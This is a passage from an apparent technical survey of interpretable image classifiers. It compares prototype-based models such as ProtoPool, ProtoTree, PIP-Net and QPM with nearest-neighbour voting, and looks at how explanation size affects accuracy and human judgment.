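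Sharing a pool of prototypes reduces the number of different prototypes in the whole model, but each species can still have ten slots. If every slot on CUB is full, 202 prototypes fill 2,000 slots, so each prototype serves about ten species on average. The same calculation for cars, with 195 prototypes and 196 car models, also gives about ten, but the paper reports an average of 2.73. Many slots may have ended up without a prototype, in which case the model would use far fewer than ten per class.

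Some prototypes are shared by more than thirty car models. Nine models share another prototype, which Rymarczyk and colleagues describe as a convex tailgate. Most of the nine are luxury cars, but they also include the Fiat 500.

### ProtoPool's accuracy

The table gives accuracy, with the number of prototypes in brackets. The ProtoPNet results are for ten prototypes per class.

| Dataset | Underlying network | ProtoPNet | ProtoPShare | ProtoPool |
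|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | ResNet-34 | 79.2% (2,000) | 74.7% (400) | 80.3% (202) |
| CUB | ResNet-152 | 78.0% (2,000) | 73.6% (1,000) | 81.5% (202) |
| CUB | DenseNet-121 | 80.2% (2,000) | 74.7% (1,000) | 73.6% (202) |
| CUB | DenseNet-161 | 80.1% (2,000) | 76.5% (600) | 80.3% (202) |
| Stanford Cars | ResNet-34 | 86.1% (1,960) | 86.4% (480) | 89.3% (195) |

With four of these five combinations, ProtoPool is at least as accurate as ProtoPNet and uses about a tenth as many prototypes. With DenseNet-121, it is 6.6 points less accurate. A shared pool can therefore replace class-specific prototypes without losing accuracy, but only with some networks.

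The paper's claim that ProtoPool has the highest accuracy on CUB, ahead of models with many more prototypes, is true only of the version first trained on iNaturalist. With ResNet-34, TesNet reached 82.7% on CUB using 2,000 prototypes, 2.4 points more than ProtoPool, and was 3.3 points ahead on cars.

A larger pool does not close this gap, because ProtoPool's accuracy stopped rising at around 200 prototypes and at around ten slots per class. Rymarczyk and colleagues have no clear explanation, but they suspect that the prototypes become entangled and suggest forcing them apart, as TesNet does.

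ProtoPool's training objective is also complicated. A designer must set the weights of its five terms, along with the temperature schedule, which according to the paper requires a careful search. Carretero and colleagues consider this a drawback because one aim of pooling was to simplify training.

### What people judged in the ProtoPool study

Rymarczyk and colleagues showed 40 crowdworkers training photographs overlaid with a prototype's heat map and asked them to rate how salient the marked feature was, from 1 to 5. Each person rated 60 images. The average rating was 3.66 for ProtoPool, 2.85 for ProtoPool without focal similarity, and 2.87 for ProtoTree.

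The paper also lists how often people gave each rating, so the averages can be calculated separately for each dataset. On birds, ProtoPool averaged 3.86 and ProtoTree 2.50. On cars, the averages were 3.47 and 3.23. Most of ProtoPool's advantage therefore came from birds.

Focal similarity favours small, concentrated areas, which people probably find more salient, so the study shows that it works as designed. A bright spot on a branch could also get a high rating. Participants did not judge whether the prototype marked part of a bird, whether it meant the same thing for every species that used it, or whether a small pool helped them understand the model.

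### Crowded prototypes and background on CUB

ProtoPool did much worse on birds in the 2025 comparison by Schlinge and colleagues, where it was 2.9 points less accurate than ProtoPNet. Its prototype vectors were even more crowded together than ProtoPNet's, and the prototypes seemed to respond to general shapes and colours instead of distinct parts.

The last layer was also harder to follow. ProtoPool starts with only positive weights, but after training on birds, it had more than one negative weight for every two positive ones. On cars, it had about one negative weight for every nine positive ones.

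Schlinge and colleagues also found that ProtoPool had a larger share of its highlighted area outside the bird than any other model they compared. They point out that many species appear against the same kinds of background, so leaves or water are obvious features for species to share. There is less reason for a class-specific prototype to represent them. Meinert and colleagues also found that ProtoPool and PIP-Net focused mostly on the background in CUB images.

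The measurement always highlights the top 5% of the heat map, even if the map is almost flat. Both studies found that, for every model, the heat map was on average about as strong on the bird as around it. The highlighted background may therefore have mattered only slightly more than the bird itself.

Shorter prototypes may also have put ProtoPool at a disadvantage on birds. Schlinge and colleagues used prototypes with 128 numbers for both birds and cars, whereas the original ProtoPool used 256 for birds and 128 for cars. Halving the length leaves less room to keep 205 prototypes apart, which could be one reason ProtoPool did worse on birds than on cars. It can't be the only reason, because ProtoPNet had the same shorter vectors and overlapped the background less. Prototype length also doesn't explain why ProtoPool reached only 83.3% on cars, compared with 88.9% in the original paper, because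 both used 128 numbers for cars.

Schlinge and colleagues attribute this to cars sharing simple parts such as tyres, which basic shapes and colours can represent, while bird species share more complex features. They also tested the models on a dataset of animals in which the model has to recognise 49 visible attributes, such as stripes, instead of naming the animal. ProtoPool's accuracy was 46.3%, against 43.9% for ProtoPNet, a difference well within the variation between runs. The models differed more in the last layer, where 96% of ProtoPool's weights were zero, compared with 18% of ProtoPNet's.

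## Using fewer prototypes in each decision

Sharing prototypes makes the model smaller but does not necessarily shorten a single explanation. For example, most of ProtoPool's shared prototypes are active on an average bird photograph. The designs below limit how many prototypes each decision uses, though some keep far more prototypes in the model than ProtoPool does.

### ProtoTree's path of yes-or-no questions

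*Neural Prototype Trees for Interpretable Fine-grained Image Recognition* (Nauta, van Bree and Seifert, 2020) arranges the prototypes in a binary tree. The paper uses the game *Guess Who?* as an analogy for how the tree classifies a photograph. Each branching point holds one prototype. A photograph that contains the prototype goes right, and one that lacks it goes left. Every path ends in a leaf, which stores a probability for each species.

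During training, a photograph goes both ways at once. If d is the distance from the prototype to the nearest patch, the two shares are

share going right = exp(−d)

share going left = 1 − exp(−d)

In one of the paper's examples, the tree identifies a scarlet tanager by a red chest, a black wing and the absence of a black stripe near the eye. Suppose exp(−d) is 0.9 for the chest, 0.8 for the wing and 0.1 for the stripe. The tanager's leaf then gets a weight of 0.9 × 0.8 × (1 − 0.1), or about 65%, and the other leaves share the remaining 35%. The model uses these weights to average the leaves' probabilities, so at this stage every prototype in the tree affects every decision.

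After training, Nauta and colleagues convert the tree so that each photograph follows a single path. One method goes right at each node where the share going right is above 0.5, which means a distance below 0.69. It reached 82.07% accuracy on CUB and gave the same answer as the original tree for 98.7% of photographs. The other method follows the path to the leaf with the largest share. It reached 82.19% accuracy and agreed with the original tree for 99.9% of photographs. Both methods use an average of 8.3 prototypes per photograph, ranging from 3 to 9.

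The slightly less accurate method suits a short explanation better because its prediction depends only on the prototypes along the path. With the other method, prototypes elsewhere in the tree also affect which leaf has the largest share, but the explanation leaves them out.

A tree of height 9 starts with 511 prototypes and 512 leaves. After training, most leaves either clearly favor one species or give all 200 nearly equal probabilities. Nauta and colleagues remove every leaf whose highest probability is at most 1%, twice the 0.5% each species would have if all were equally likely. When all the leaves below a node are gone, they remove its prototypes too. This removed 60.5% of the prototypes on CUB, leaving about 202, and lowered accuracy by only 0.014 percentage points. The loss is small because a leaf with equal probabilities adds the same amount to every species' score, so it cannot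 change which species scores highest. ProtoPNet's pruning rule, by contrast, can delete prototypes that the model still needs.

Pruning shortens the explanations for birds only slightly, from nine prototypes on every path to an average of 8.3. On Stanford Cars, it reduces the number from 11 on every path to an average of 8.5. Neither average could fall much further without a loss of accuracy, since telling 200 equally common species apart takes about 7.6 yes-or-no answers on average.

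### Why "absent" needs explaining too

An explanation can show a prototype that is present beside the matching region of the photograph, but an absent prototype has no matching region, so the reader has to search the whole photograph to check that it is absent. An absence is also ambiguous, because the scarlet tanager may have no stripe near its eye, or a twig may be covering the eye.

The cutoff makes explanations harder to check, because a prototype can be marked "absent" when a fairly similar patch just missed the threshold. For example, a patch at a distance of 0.6 counts as a match, but one at 0.8 does not. It would help if the explanation also showed the nearest patch for each absent prototype, along with its distance.

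Nauta and colleagues consider it an advantage to reason from absent prototypes, because this reduces the number of prototypes needed and resembles the way people reason. Chen and colleagues had tried to avoid such reasoning in ProtoPNet. In a full tree, one leaf can be reached only through "absent" answers, so its explanation would list only features the bird lacks.

Prototypes near the root are also sometimes less clear than those near the leaves. Every photograph passes through the root, so the root's prototype has to divide all 200 species into two groups, and few bird parts do that neatly. *PIP Net* measures a prototype's purity, which is how often its ten best-matching patches contain the same body part. On the training photographs, purity was 0.13 for ProtoTree and 0.44 for ProtoPNet. ProtoTree's explanations are much shorter, but its prototypes are harder to interpret.

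Some prototypes show background. One tree uses a green leaf to tell a gray catbird from a black tern, because the terns in the training photographs usually have sky or water around them. The short explanation makes this mistake easy to spot, since a reader has only eight prototypes to check on the path.

ProtoTree's accuracy on CUB was 3 points above ProtoPNet's 79.2%, but its underlying network had been pretrained on iNaturalist. On cars, where the network was pretrained on ImageNet, its lead was only 0.5 points. Carretero and colleagues list much lower accuracy for ProtoTree than for ProtoPNet on dog breeds (58.9% versus 77.4%) and flowers (17.5% versus 92.1%). Combining five trees raised accuracy on CUB to 87.2%, but a reader may then have to follow as many as 45 prototypes.

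### How PIP-Net matches patches to prototypes

PIP-Net's underlying network has one output per prototype, rather than storing prototypes as separate vectors. At each patch, a softmax turns these outputs into shares that add up to 1, so a patch with a share of 0.9 for one prototype has only 0.1 left for all the others. A prototype's activation is its highest share at any patch in the photograph, so it lies between 0 and 1.

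The softmax alone would allow a patch to divide its share evenly between many prototypes. PIP-Net discourages this in a first stage of training that uses no species labels. It changes each training photograph in two different ways, for example in colour or position, and compares the shares for the same patch:

alignment loss = −log(sum over prototypes of share in version 1 × share in version 2)

If the network assigns the patch entirely to the same prototype in both versions, the loss is 0. If it divides the patch equally between the same two prototypes in both, the sum is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. Training therefore rewards clear choices that stay the same when the picture changes in ways a person would ignore. The network could also get a loss of 0 by assigning every patch to a single prototype, so another term requires each prototype to appear at least once in every batch of training photographs.

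In the second stage, the network learns the species. Each prototype has a weight of zero or more for each species, so no prototype can lower a score. To score a species, the model multiplies each prototype's activation by its weight and adds the results. An activation of 0.9 with a weight of 5 adds 4.5 points. *PIP Net* calls this a scoring sheet. If a photograph contains no relevant prototype, all scores stay close to zero, and the model can return no answer. With thresholds that accepted 95% of cat and dog photographs, a model for pet breeds wrongly accepted 0.9% of car photographs and 12.9% of bird photographs.

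### The training term that drives weights to zero

Classifier training usually turns scores into probabilities with exponentials. *PIP Net* gives an example with scores of 1.2, 6.5 and 2.1 for three classes. The second class gets a probability of 98.3%, so training does little to lower the other two scores. Prototypes can then keep weights for classes they are irrelevant to.

PIP-Net therefore changes each class's score during training. If p is the list of activations and w the list of the class's weights, the score becomes

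log((p·w)² + 1)

The exponential cancels the logarithm, so a class's probability is its (p·w)² + 1 divided by the total of that expression over all classes. In the example, the second class's probability is now only 84.6%. Reducing the third score from 2.1 to 0 would raise it to 92.6%, while with ordinary scores the same change would raise it from 98.3% to 99.4%. The training loss would fall by about eight times as much as with ordinary scores. Increasing a weight that is already large also adds less to the score, because the logarithm flattens high scores.

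The pressure on a score weakens as the score approaches zero, so someone still has to decide how small a weight must be to count as zero. After training, the model goes back to summing each activation times its weight, which is easier for a reader to check.

The designer of a PIP-Net sets only an upper limit on the number of prototypes, and training determines how many remain in use. The limit is 2,048 with ResNet-50 and 768 with ConvNeXt-Tiny, a newer convolutional network. The results from *PIP Net* below include some for a dataset of 37 cat and dog breeds.

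| Dataset | Underlying network | Accuracy | Global size | Local size, all classes | Local size, predicted class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | ConvNeXt-Tiny | 84.3% | 495 | 10 | 4 |
| CUB | ResNet-50 | 82.0% | 731 | 12 | 5 |
| Stanford Cars | ConvNeXt-Tiny | 88.2% | 515 | 9 | 4 |
| Stanford Cars | ResNet-50 | 86.5% | 669 | 11 | 4 |
| Pets | ConvNeXt-Tiny | 92.0% | 172 | 4 | 2 |
| Pets | ResNet-50 | 88.5% | 346 | 8 | 5 |

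The pet models ended up with far fewer prototypes than the bird models, which makes sense because there were 37 pet classes and 200 bird classes. The choice of network also affects the number of prototypes, so the designer still has some influence over it.

With ConvNeXt-Tiny on CUB, four of the ten active prototypes count towards the predicted species, and the other six affect only its rivals.

These short explanations reduce accuracy only slightly, if at all, on some datasets and by several points on others. Carretero and colleagues trained ConvNeXt-Tiny without prototypes and got 84.2% on CUB, 87.8% on cars and 91.0% on pets, all slightly below PIP-Net. However, they list PIP-Net at 80.8% on dog breeds, compared with 85.3% for the plain network, and at 91.8% on flowers, compared with 95.6%. On a set of 158 more varied ImageNet classes, PIP-Net reached 85% with 262 prototypes, compared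 with 91% for an ordinary ConvNeXt.

### What PIP-Net's few prototypes detect

Norrenbrock, Kaiser and colleagues (2025), in *QPM*, argue that PIP-Net lists few prototypes for each class because many of them simply detect that class, so that a cardinal is recognised by a cardinal detector. They measured how much of each prototype's total activation came from its most closely related class. This share averaged about 24% on birds and 37% on cars, and was 99% for some prototypes. A prototype that responded equally to all 200 bird species would have a share of 0.5%.

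The sparse weights are consistent with this. With ConvNeXt-Tiny on CUB, 99.3% of the weights are zero. The remaining weights, about 1,100, average between five and six per species but only about two per prototype.

A prototype used for one species can still show a real part, such as a cardinal's crest. PIP-Net's prototypes had a purity of 0.92 with ConvNeXt-Tiny, so most of them seem to mark a consistent body part. With ResNet-50, purity was only 0.63. The criticism is therefore stronger about what the prototype has learned than about where the box appears.

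Turbé, Bjelogrlic and colleagues (2024), in *ProtoS-ViT*, tested PIP-Net on FunnyBirds, a set of computer-generated birds whose parts are known exactly. PIP-Net used an average of one prototype for the predicted class and reached 81.2% accuracy, but it scored zero on a test of whether the explanation marks the parts that distinguish one class from another. Turbé and colleagues conclude that the network had encoded information from across the image in one patch, so the marked region had no direct connection to the feature that decided the class. This is a serious problem for a one-prototype explanation because the reader has no other prototype to consult. However, FunnyBirds is artificial, and Turbé and colleagues were proposing a rival model.

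PIP-Net is also unsuitable for classes that differ only in how many times a part occurs, because it records whether a prototype is present but not how often.

### ProtoArgNet's combined prototypes

ProtoPNet and its successors usually keep the best match for each prototype and discard its position. A bird with the right parts in the wrong places can therefore score as highly as a normal one. *ProtoArgNet* (Ayoobi, Potyka and Toni, 2025) keeps the positions and combines the parts into one "super-prototype" per class.

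The model makes a map of matches for each prototype and sets everything except the best match to zero. If two prototypes match best at the same position, the model keeps only the stronger match. Further layers then combine these maps into one map per class, whose values add up to the class's score. Positive values mark regions that support the class, and negative values mark regions that count against it.

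In one example, Ayoobi and colleagues coloured the tail of a Baird's sparrow black. The model still recognised the species, and its map showed the head as evidence for that species and the tail as evidence against it. A model with only positive weights could not have shown the evidence against.

ProtoArgNet reached 85.4% accuracy on CUB and 89.3% on Stanford Cars. On SHAPES, a dataset in which the arrangement of shapes matters, it reached 99.8%, while eight other prototype models were all close to 50%. Its combined prototypes therefore contain information that a list of separate best matches lacks.

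A super-prototype can combine several prototypes, though, so it is not comparable with one ProtoPNet prototype. Peng and colleagues list ProtoArgNet as using 49 prototypes to explain a class. They do not say how they got this number, but a 7 by 7 grid has 49 positions, and ProtoArgNet allows one active prototype at each. A reader who accepts the coloured map as it is has one thing to look at, but a reader who wants to know what the model matched in each region may have dozens.

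The layers that combine the parts also need explaining. Ayoobi and colleagues simplify them by grouping intermediate maps with similar values and drawing each group as one step in a diagram. Users can choose how much to simplify. If the grouped maps are similar but not identical, the diagram only approximates the original calculation.

### ProtoSolo's single best match

ProtoSolo uses only the most similar prototype of each class. Peng and colleagues train its last layer so that weights between different classes are almost zero, so a class's score is its best similarity times a single weight. In their example, a photograph of a Laysan albatross has a similarity of 4.99 to a prototype of that species, which gives the species a score of 15.89. The photograph's best similarity to a western gull prototype is 1.92, which gives that species a score of 5.11.

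Given these numbers, the weight is about 3.18 for the albatross and 2.66 for the gull. The more similar prototype does not always get the higher score. For example, a similarity of 4.2 to the albatross would score higher than a similarity of 5.0 to the gull, so the explanation has to show the weight as well as the picture.

| Model | Prototypes counted per class | CUB | Stanford Cars |
|---|---|---|---|
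| ProtoSolo | 1 | 74.9% | 89.5% |
| ST-ProtoPNet | 10 | 83.6% | 88.7% |
| ProtoPNet | 10 | 79.2% | 86.1% |

Wang and colleagues' ST-ProtoPNet combines prototypes near the boundary between species with prototypes far from it. ProtoSolo is 8.7 points less accurate than ST-ProtoPNet on birds and 0.8 points more accurate on cars. A single match seems to be enough to identify car models but not bird species, as with ProtoPNet trained with one prototype per class.

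ProtoSolo also uses a different kind of prototype. ProtoPNet compares one patch at a time, using all the numbers that describe it. ProtoSolo's underlying network produces 64 feature maps, each showing how strongly one learned pattern appears at each of the 49 positions. A ProtoSolo prototype is one of these maps, so it covers the whole photograph. Using whole maps instead of patches raised accuracy by 2.4 points on birds and 1.7 on cars, which Peng and colleagues attribute to the additional information in a whole map.

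But a whole map is harder to interpret than a part. The model compares a prototype with all 64 maps and takes the closest, and the formula doesn't require both to represent the same learned pattern. In principle, a prototype from a map of dark feathers could match a map of bright feathers if both had the same layout. The layout would also change if the bird faced the other way. The yellow box in the explanation marks where the map is strongest, but it cannot show which pattern the map represents.

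Peng and colleagues omit projection, so their prototypes do not exactly match any part of a training photograph. They are still very close, with an average distance of 0.01 to the nearest training map, compared with 1.36 for a ProtoPNet trained without projection.

To classify a bird, ProtoSolo still compares it with all ten prototypes of every species and then ranks the best match from each of the 200 species. The explanation shows only the top-ranked match.

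### A fixed number of features per class

QPM (Quadratic Programming Enhanced Model) gives every class exactly five of the model's 50 features. A feature is one of the network's learned patterns, averaged over the whole image. Each weight is either 1 or 0, so a class's score is the sum of its five features. With 200 bird species, an average of 20 species share each feature. There are about 2.1 million ways to choose five features from 50, more than enough to give each species a different set.

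Norrenbrock and colleagues start with an ordinary trained ResNet-50, which has 2,048 features, and choose the 50 and their assignment to classes by solving one large optimisation problem. The solution should have a high total for

(correlation of features with their classes) − (similarity between chosen features) + (preference for features that respond in a small area)

Every class must have five features, and no two classes may have the same five. Solving for the assignments usually took less than four hours for birds or cars. The researchers then trained the network further with the assignments fixed, so that each feature adapted to the classes it was assigned to.

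The equal weights make classes easy to compare. In one model, the Rottweiler and the Doberman share four features and differ only in a head feature. The shared features add the same amount to both scores, so the model can only tell the two breeds apart by the head. As expected, it mistook a Doberman for a Rottweiler in a photograph that did not show the dog's head. *CHiQPM* (2025) changes the optimisation so that more pairs of classes differ in exactly one feature.

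Carretero and colleagues' OPAL also has five units per class, but classes don't share units, so 200 species need 1,000 units. Carretero and colleagues list as limitations this lack of sharing and the fixed number of units per class, since some classes are more varied than others.

ProtoS-ViT lets the number vary and penalises long explanations directly. For each prototype, it multiplies activation by weight to get the contribution to a class, and part of its penalty is

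(sum of contributions)² / (sum of squared contributions)

If n contributions are equal and the rest are zero, this quantity equals n. One contribution of 1 and nine of 0.1 give 3.3, because small contributions count for less than large ones. The penalty acts on what the model uses for a photograph, whereas PIP-Net's training term mainly reduces the weights. Turbé and colleagues also print the share of the score that the displayed prototypes account for, so readers can see how much is missing.

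The table compares these models on CUB. Its last column gives the accuracy of a similar network without the restriction.

| Model | Underlying network | Units in total | Units per decision, predicted class | Accuracy | Without the restriction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoS-ViT | DINOv2 | 39 | 6 | 85.2% | 90.5% |
| QPM | ResNet-50 | 50 | 5 | 85.1% | 86.6% |
| PIP-Net | ConvNeXt-Tiny | 495 | 4 | 84.3% | 84.2% |
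| OPAL | ConvNeXt-Tiny | 1,000 | 5 | 85.6% | 84.2% |

All four networks use four to six units for the predicted species, and their accuracies differ by only 1.3 points, although OPAL has about 25 times as many units as ProtoS-ViT. A short explanation evidently does not require a small model. It is harder to judge how much the restriction reduces accuracy because the networks differ, but ProtoS-ViT lost the most accuracy and had the fewest units.

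On Stanford Cars, QPM reached 91.8% accuracy, 0.3 points below the unrestricted network. On ImageNet's 1,000 classes, also using 50 features, it reached 74.2%, compared with 76.1% for the unrestricted network.

### The cost of 50 shared features

A feature shared by 20 bird species or 100 ImageNet classes may respond to several unrelated things. In *MonoQPM*, Norrenbrock, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) looked for these separate meanings in trained QPMs. For each feature, they took correctly classified training images from its classes and recorded which parts of the network's earlier layers were active. If the images formed separate groups, they treated each group as a different concept.

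They found an average of 2.58 concepts per feature on CUB, 2.38 on Stanford Cars and 4.93 on ImageNet. The average was above two in every configuration they tried on birds, cars and aircraft, and was generally higher when each feature was used for more classes. As a check, they trained QPMs on birds and cars together. Many features were used for both, and the method separated the birds from the cars perfectly without any information about which was which.

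MonoQPM splits each feature into its separate concepts and assigns each class only the concepts it shows. The top prediction stays the same, but unlikely classes get fewer points for concepts they don't show. On ImageNet, a list of candidate classes that contains the right answer 88% of the time could be a third shorter. For birds, the 50 features become about 129 concepts, so a reader has more than twice as many to learn, although each species' score is still the sum of five numbers.

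## How many retrieved cases vote and how many a person can inspect

Lowering k, the number of neighbours that vote, shortens a nearest-neighbour explanation without retraining. On ImageNet, five votes are almost as accurate as nine, so a person could look at every case behind a decision with little loss of accuracy. But many systems use more than five votes and display only some of the cases that voted.

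### Accuracy at different values of k

*Image Recognition with Vision and Language Embeddings of VLMs* tests k from 1 to 51 on ImageNet's validation photographs. The researchers found the neighbours with SigLIP 2, a network trained to match pictures with text, and gave each neighbour an equal vote. They repeated the test with 100 or 10 randomly chosen stored photographs per class instead of the full training set, which has about 1,280 per class.

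| k | All stored photographs | 100 per class | 10 per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83.7% | 79.1% | 70.5% |
| 3 | 85.5% | 81.1% | 72.1% |
| 5 | 86.2% | 82.2% | 73.2% |
| 7 | 86.3% | 82.5% | 73.4% |
| 9 | 86.6% | 82.6% | 73.4% |
| 11 | 86.6% | 82.6% | – |
| 21 | 86.3% | 82.3% | – |
| 51 | 85.4% | 81.2% | – |

With the full set, accuracy is highest at nine votes. It is 0.4 points lower at five votes, a difference of about 195 of the 50,000 validation photographs, and 2.9 points lower at one vote.

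Extra neighbours help because they can outvote a misleading one, but they would help far more if their errors were independent. A single neighbour is right 83.7% of the time, so a majority of three independent neighbours would be right 92.9% of the time. Actual accuracy with three votes is only 85.5%. A photograph with one misleading neighbour apparently tends to have several, perhaps because two classes look alike or because many training labels are wrong. Accuracy falls again beyond about ten votes because the added neighbours are less similar to the photograph and more often belong to another class.

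The best k was between 7 and 11 for every image network in the comparison, even when the researchers swapped the training and validation sets, which cut the number of stored photographs by a factor of 26. A larger archive therefore does not need more votes. Storing fewer photographs reduced accuracy much more than using fewer votes did, at least when the researchers picked the photographs at random instead of with a condensation method.

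Picking the best k on the validation photographs could slightly inflate the measured accuracy. But choosing k by cross-validation, which repeatedly holds back part of the training set for testing, still gave an accuracy of 86.55%.

No single k suits every photograph. Picking the best k for each class would raise accuracy to 88.65%, and picking it for each photograph would raise it to 91.38%, though both require knowing the right answers. Some classes would gain up to 20 points, including ones that closely resemble others, such as the Border collie. These gains suggest that a fixed k gives some photographs too many votes and others too few.

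### From one vote to 75 per layer

Other systems use very different values of k. *Identifying Prompted Artist Names from Generated Images* (2025) describes classifiers that identify which artist someone named in a prompt to an image generator. They use only the nearest case because adding more votes barely changed accuracy. *Deep Learning for Taxol Exposure Analysis* (2025) classifies images of cells using five neighbours, a number chosen by testing. In both systems, a person could easily inspect every case that votes.

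*Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy* uses votes from 20 retrieved cases in its bird and ImageNet classifier. It tested 10, 20, 50 and 100 and found 20 the most accurate, but it tested nothing below 10, so seven or nine votes might have worked as well.

Papernot and McDaniel also chose their 75 neighbours per layer by testing. Replacing the network's usual output with these neighbours hardly changed its accuracy, which went from 99.2% to 99.1% on handwritten digits, from 90.6% to 90.9% on house numbers and from 93.4% to 93.6% on traffic signs.

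One likely reason for such a large k is that the method also uses the neighbours to measure how well the training data supports a prediction. For each possible class, it counts the neighbours at all layers that have a different label, then compares this count with the counts for examples whose class is known. A small k would make this measure very coarse, because the count at a single layer can take only six values with five neighbours, compared with 76 values with 75 neighbours.

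Papernot and McDaniel illustrate one prediction with ten neighbours from the last hidden layer. A network had labelled a photograph of Barack Obama throwing an American football as "basketball". The ten neighbours were all basketball players, seven black and three white, often with a ball in the air near the top of the picture. When the researchers cropped out the football, the prediction changed to "racket" and the neighbours became white tennis players on grass. They concluded that the ball had probably contributed to the first prediction, possibly together with skin colour. With ten pictures, a reader can see which features vary and which stay the same, whereas one or two would have left many more explanations open.

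### Weighting votes by distance or rank

With equal votes, a distant neighbour counts as much as the nearest one. Geirhos and colleagues compared this with three rules that give nearer neighbours more weight:

- Distance voting uses exp(−distance).
- Softmax voting also uses an exponential, but divides the distance by 0.07 first.
- Rank voting uses 1/(2 + rank), with rank 0 for the nearest neighbour.

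If two neighbours are at distances of 0.2 and 0.3, distance voting gives the nearer one only 11% more weight, which is close to equal voting. Softmax voting gives it about four times the weight of the farther one. Rank voting uses only the order of the neighbours, so the nearest gets a weight of 1/2, the second 1/3 and the hundredth 1/101.

The rule for weighting votes makes little difference when k, the number of neighbours, is small. With DINOv2 and ten neighbours, all four rules reached between 83.2% and 83.5% on ImageNet. With 100 neighbours, equal voting fell to 81.4%, hardly better than the 81.1% from a single neighbour, while softmax voting fell to 82.9% and rank voting to 83.3%. A good weighting rule therefore mainly limits the accuracy lost when k is too large.

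### The effective number of neighbours

When weights are unequal, k overstates how many cases matter. The effective number of neighbours takes the weights into account. After scaling the weights so that they add up to 1, it is

1 / (w₁² + w₂² + … + w_k²)

Suppose five neighbours have weights of 0.5, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. The squares add up to 0.25 + 0.04 + 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.32, so the effective number is 1/0.32, or about 3.1. It would be 5 if all five had a weight of 0.2, and 1 if one neighbour had all the weight.

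The effective number measures how concentrated the vote is, but it does not depend on the labels. If the first case in the example is a house sparrow and the other four are song sparrows, the vote is tied at 0.5 each. A reader who saw only the three heaviest cases would think the house sparrow led by 0.5 to 0.3.

The table applies the formula to rank voting. The accuracies for DINOv2 come from Geirhos and colleagues, and the last two columns are calculated from the weights.

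| k | Accuracy, equal votes | Accuracy, rank voting | Effective number, rank voting | Share of the vote held by the five nearest, rank voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 83.2% | 83.5% | 7.3 | 72% |
| 20 | 82.9% | 83.6% | 11.7 | 55% |
| 50 | 82.1% | 83.5% | 19.8 | 41% |
| 100 | 81.4% | 83.3% | 27.7 | 35% |

With rank voting, accuracy stays within 0.3 points from k = 10 to k = 100, while the effective number almost quadruples. Accuracy alone gives a designer no strong reason to prefer any of these values, but a smaller k is easier to explain, because five pictures represent 72% of the vote at k = 10 and only 35% at k = 100.

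Weaker image networks may benefit slightly more from extra neighbours. With CLIP, an older network trained on images and text, the accuracy of rank voting rose only from 79.3% with 10 neighbours to 79.7% with 30, and stayed there up to 100.

Some weighting rules give certain neighbours a weight of exactly zero, so the explanation can leave them out without hiding any votes. *GraphNNK* (2026) describes a classifier of this kind for graphs (networks of linked points). At one stage of training, it reached 82.7% accuracy, compared with 77.9% for an ordinary linear layer on the same representation. At the end of training, it was generally less accurate than the linear layer.

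Geirhos and colleagues also tried replacing the vote with a language model. They gave Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model from 2024, the new photograph along with its 50 nearest neighbours and their labels. It reached 88.5% accuracy, compared with 69.6% when given only the new photograph. This method has no list of weights, so nobody can calculate an effective number. A reader would have 50 photographs to inspect and no way to tell which mattered most.

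### Experiments on judging a classifier's answer

Researchers often test retrieved cases by asking people whether a classifier's answer is right. *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021) compared three neighbours with heat maps of the parts of a photograph that influenced the classifier. *Visual correspondence-based explanations* used up to five neighbours, in some versions with boxes around matching patches. *PCNN* (Nguyen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) compared two ways of choosing five neighbours. The table gives participants' accuracy in each experiment.

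| Experiment | Photographs | Cases shown | Accuracy | Accuracy in the comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen | ImageNet | 3 | 76.1% | 72.4% (no cases) |
| Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen | Dog breeds | 3 | 57.2% | 61.7% (no cases) |
| *Visual correspondence-based explanations* | ImageNet | Up to 5 | 75.8% | 81.6% (no cases) |
| *Visual correspondence-based explanations* | CUB | Up to 5 | 64.8% | 65.5% (no cases) |
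| *PCNN* | CUB | 5, from five species | 64.6% | 54.6% (5, from one species) |

Retrieved cases helped in one of the four comparisons against showing no cases. The rows do not show whether three cases are better than five, because the experiments differed in their classifiers, photographs and shares of wrong answers.

### Three neighbours compared with heat maps

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen tested 161 people on ImageNet and 159 on dog breeds, with at least 30 for each type of explanation. Each person answered 30 scored questions. Everyone saw a photograph, the classifier's answer and its confidence score. One group also saw the three nearest training photographs with the predicted label. These neighbours did not vote on the label, because an ordinary network had already chosen it.

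On ImageNet, people were also more accurate with the three neighbours than with either of two common kinds of heat map (72.6% and 73.9%). In one example, the classifier mistook a bee-eater for a lorikeet. A heat map only marked the bird, but the neighbours showed a blue and orange pattern that the bird in the photograph did not have, so people could see that the answer was wrong.

The same method worked less well for dogs. When the classifier confused two breeds, the neighbours often looked almost identical to the dog in the photograph. Most participants did not know the breeds well enough to tell them apart, and the neighbours gave them another reason to accept the answer.

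The low accuracy on dogs also depends on the mix of test photographs. The classifier got two-thirds of them wrong, including some that the researchers had altered slightly to fool it. When the researchers left out the altered photographs and weighted the rest by how often each kind occurs in practice, people shown three neighbours reached 82.9% accuracy. This was higher than with any other explanation, and higher than the 81.1% from accepting or rejecting answers automatically by confidence score. Explanations that encourage people to accept answers lead to higher accuracy when more of the answers are right.

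The researchers repeated the ImageNet experiment with 11 machine-learning experts. The six who saw neighbours were right 76.7% of the time, and the five who saw heat maps were right 68.0% of the time. The groups were very small, and the participants' expertise was in machine learning rather than in the things photographed.

### Five neighbours on bird photographs

The bird experiment in *Visual correspondence-based explanations* had 355 participants, about 60 for each of six types of explanation. Half of the classifier's answers were wrong, so a participant who accepted every answer would have scored 50%.

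People who saw neighbours accepted more of the wrong answers than people who didn't (67% compared with 59%), but they also accepted more of the right ones. Overall accuracy does not show this second difference directly, but it implies that they accepted about 96% of right answers, compared with 90% in the group without neighbours.

The effect in everyday use would depend on how often the classifier is right. If it is right 85% of the time, about as often as the bird classifier in this experiment, and people behave as they did in the study, those with neighbours would judge 86.8% of answers correctly and those without would judge 82.6% correctly. The neighbours would improve overall accuracy even though people would miss more mistakes (about 10 in every 100 answers instead of 9). Someone who accepted every answer would score 85%, so looking at the neighbours would be only slightly more accurate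 than that.

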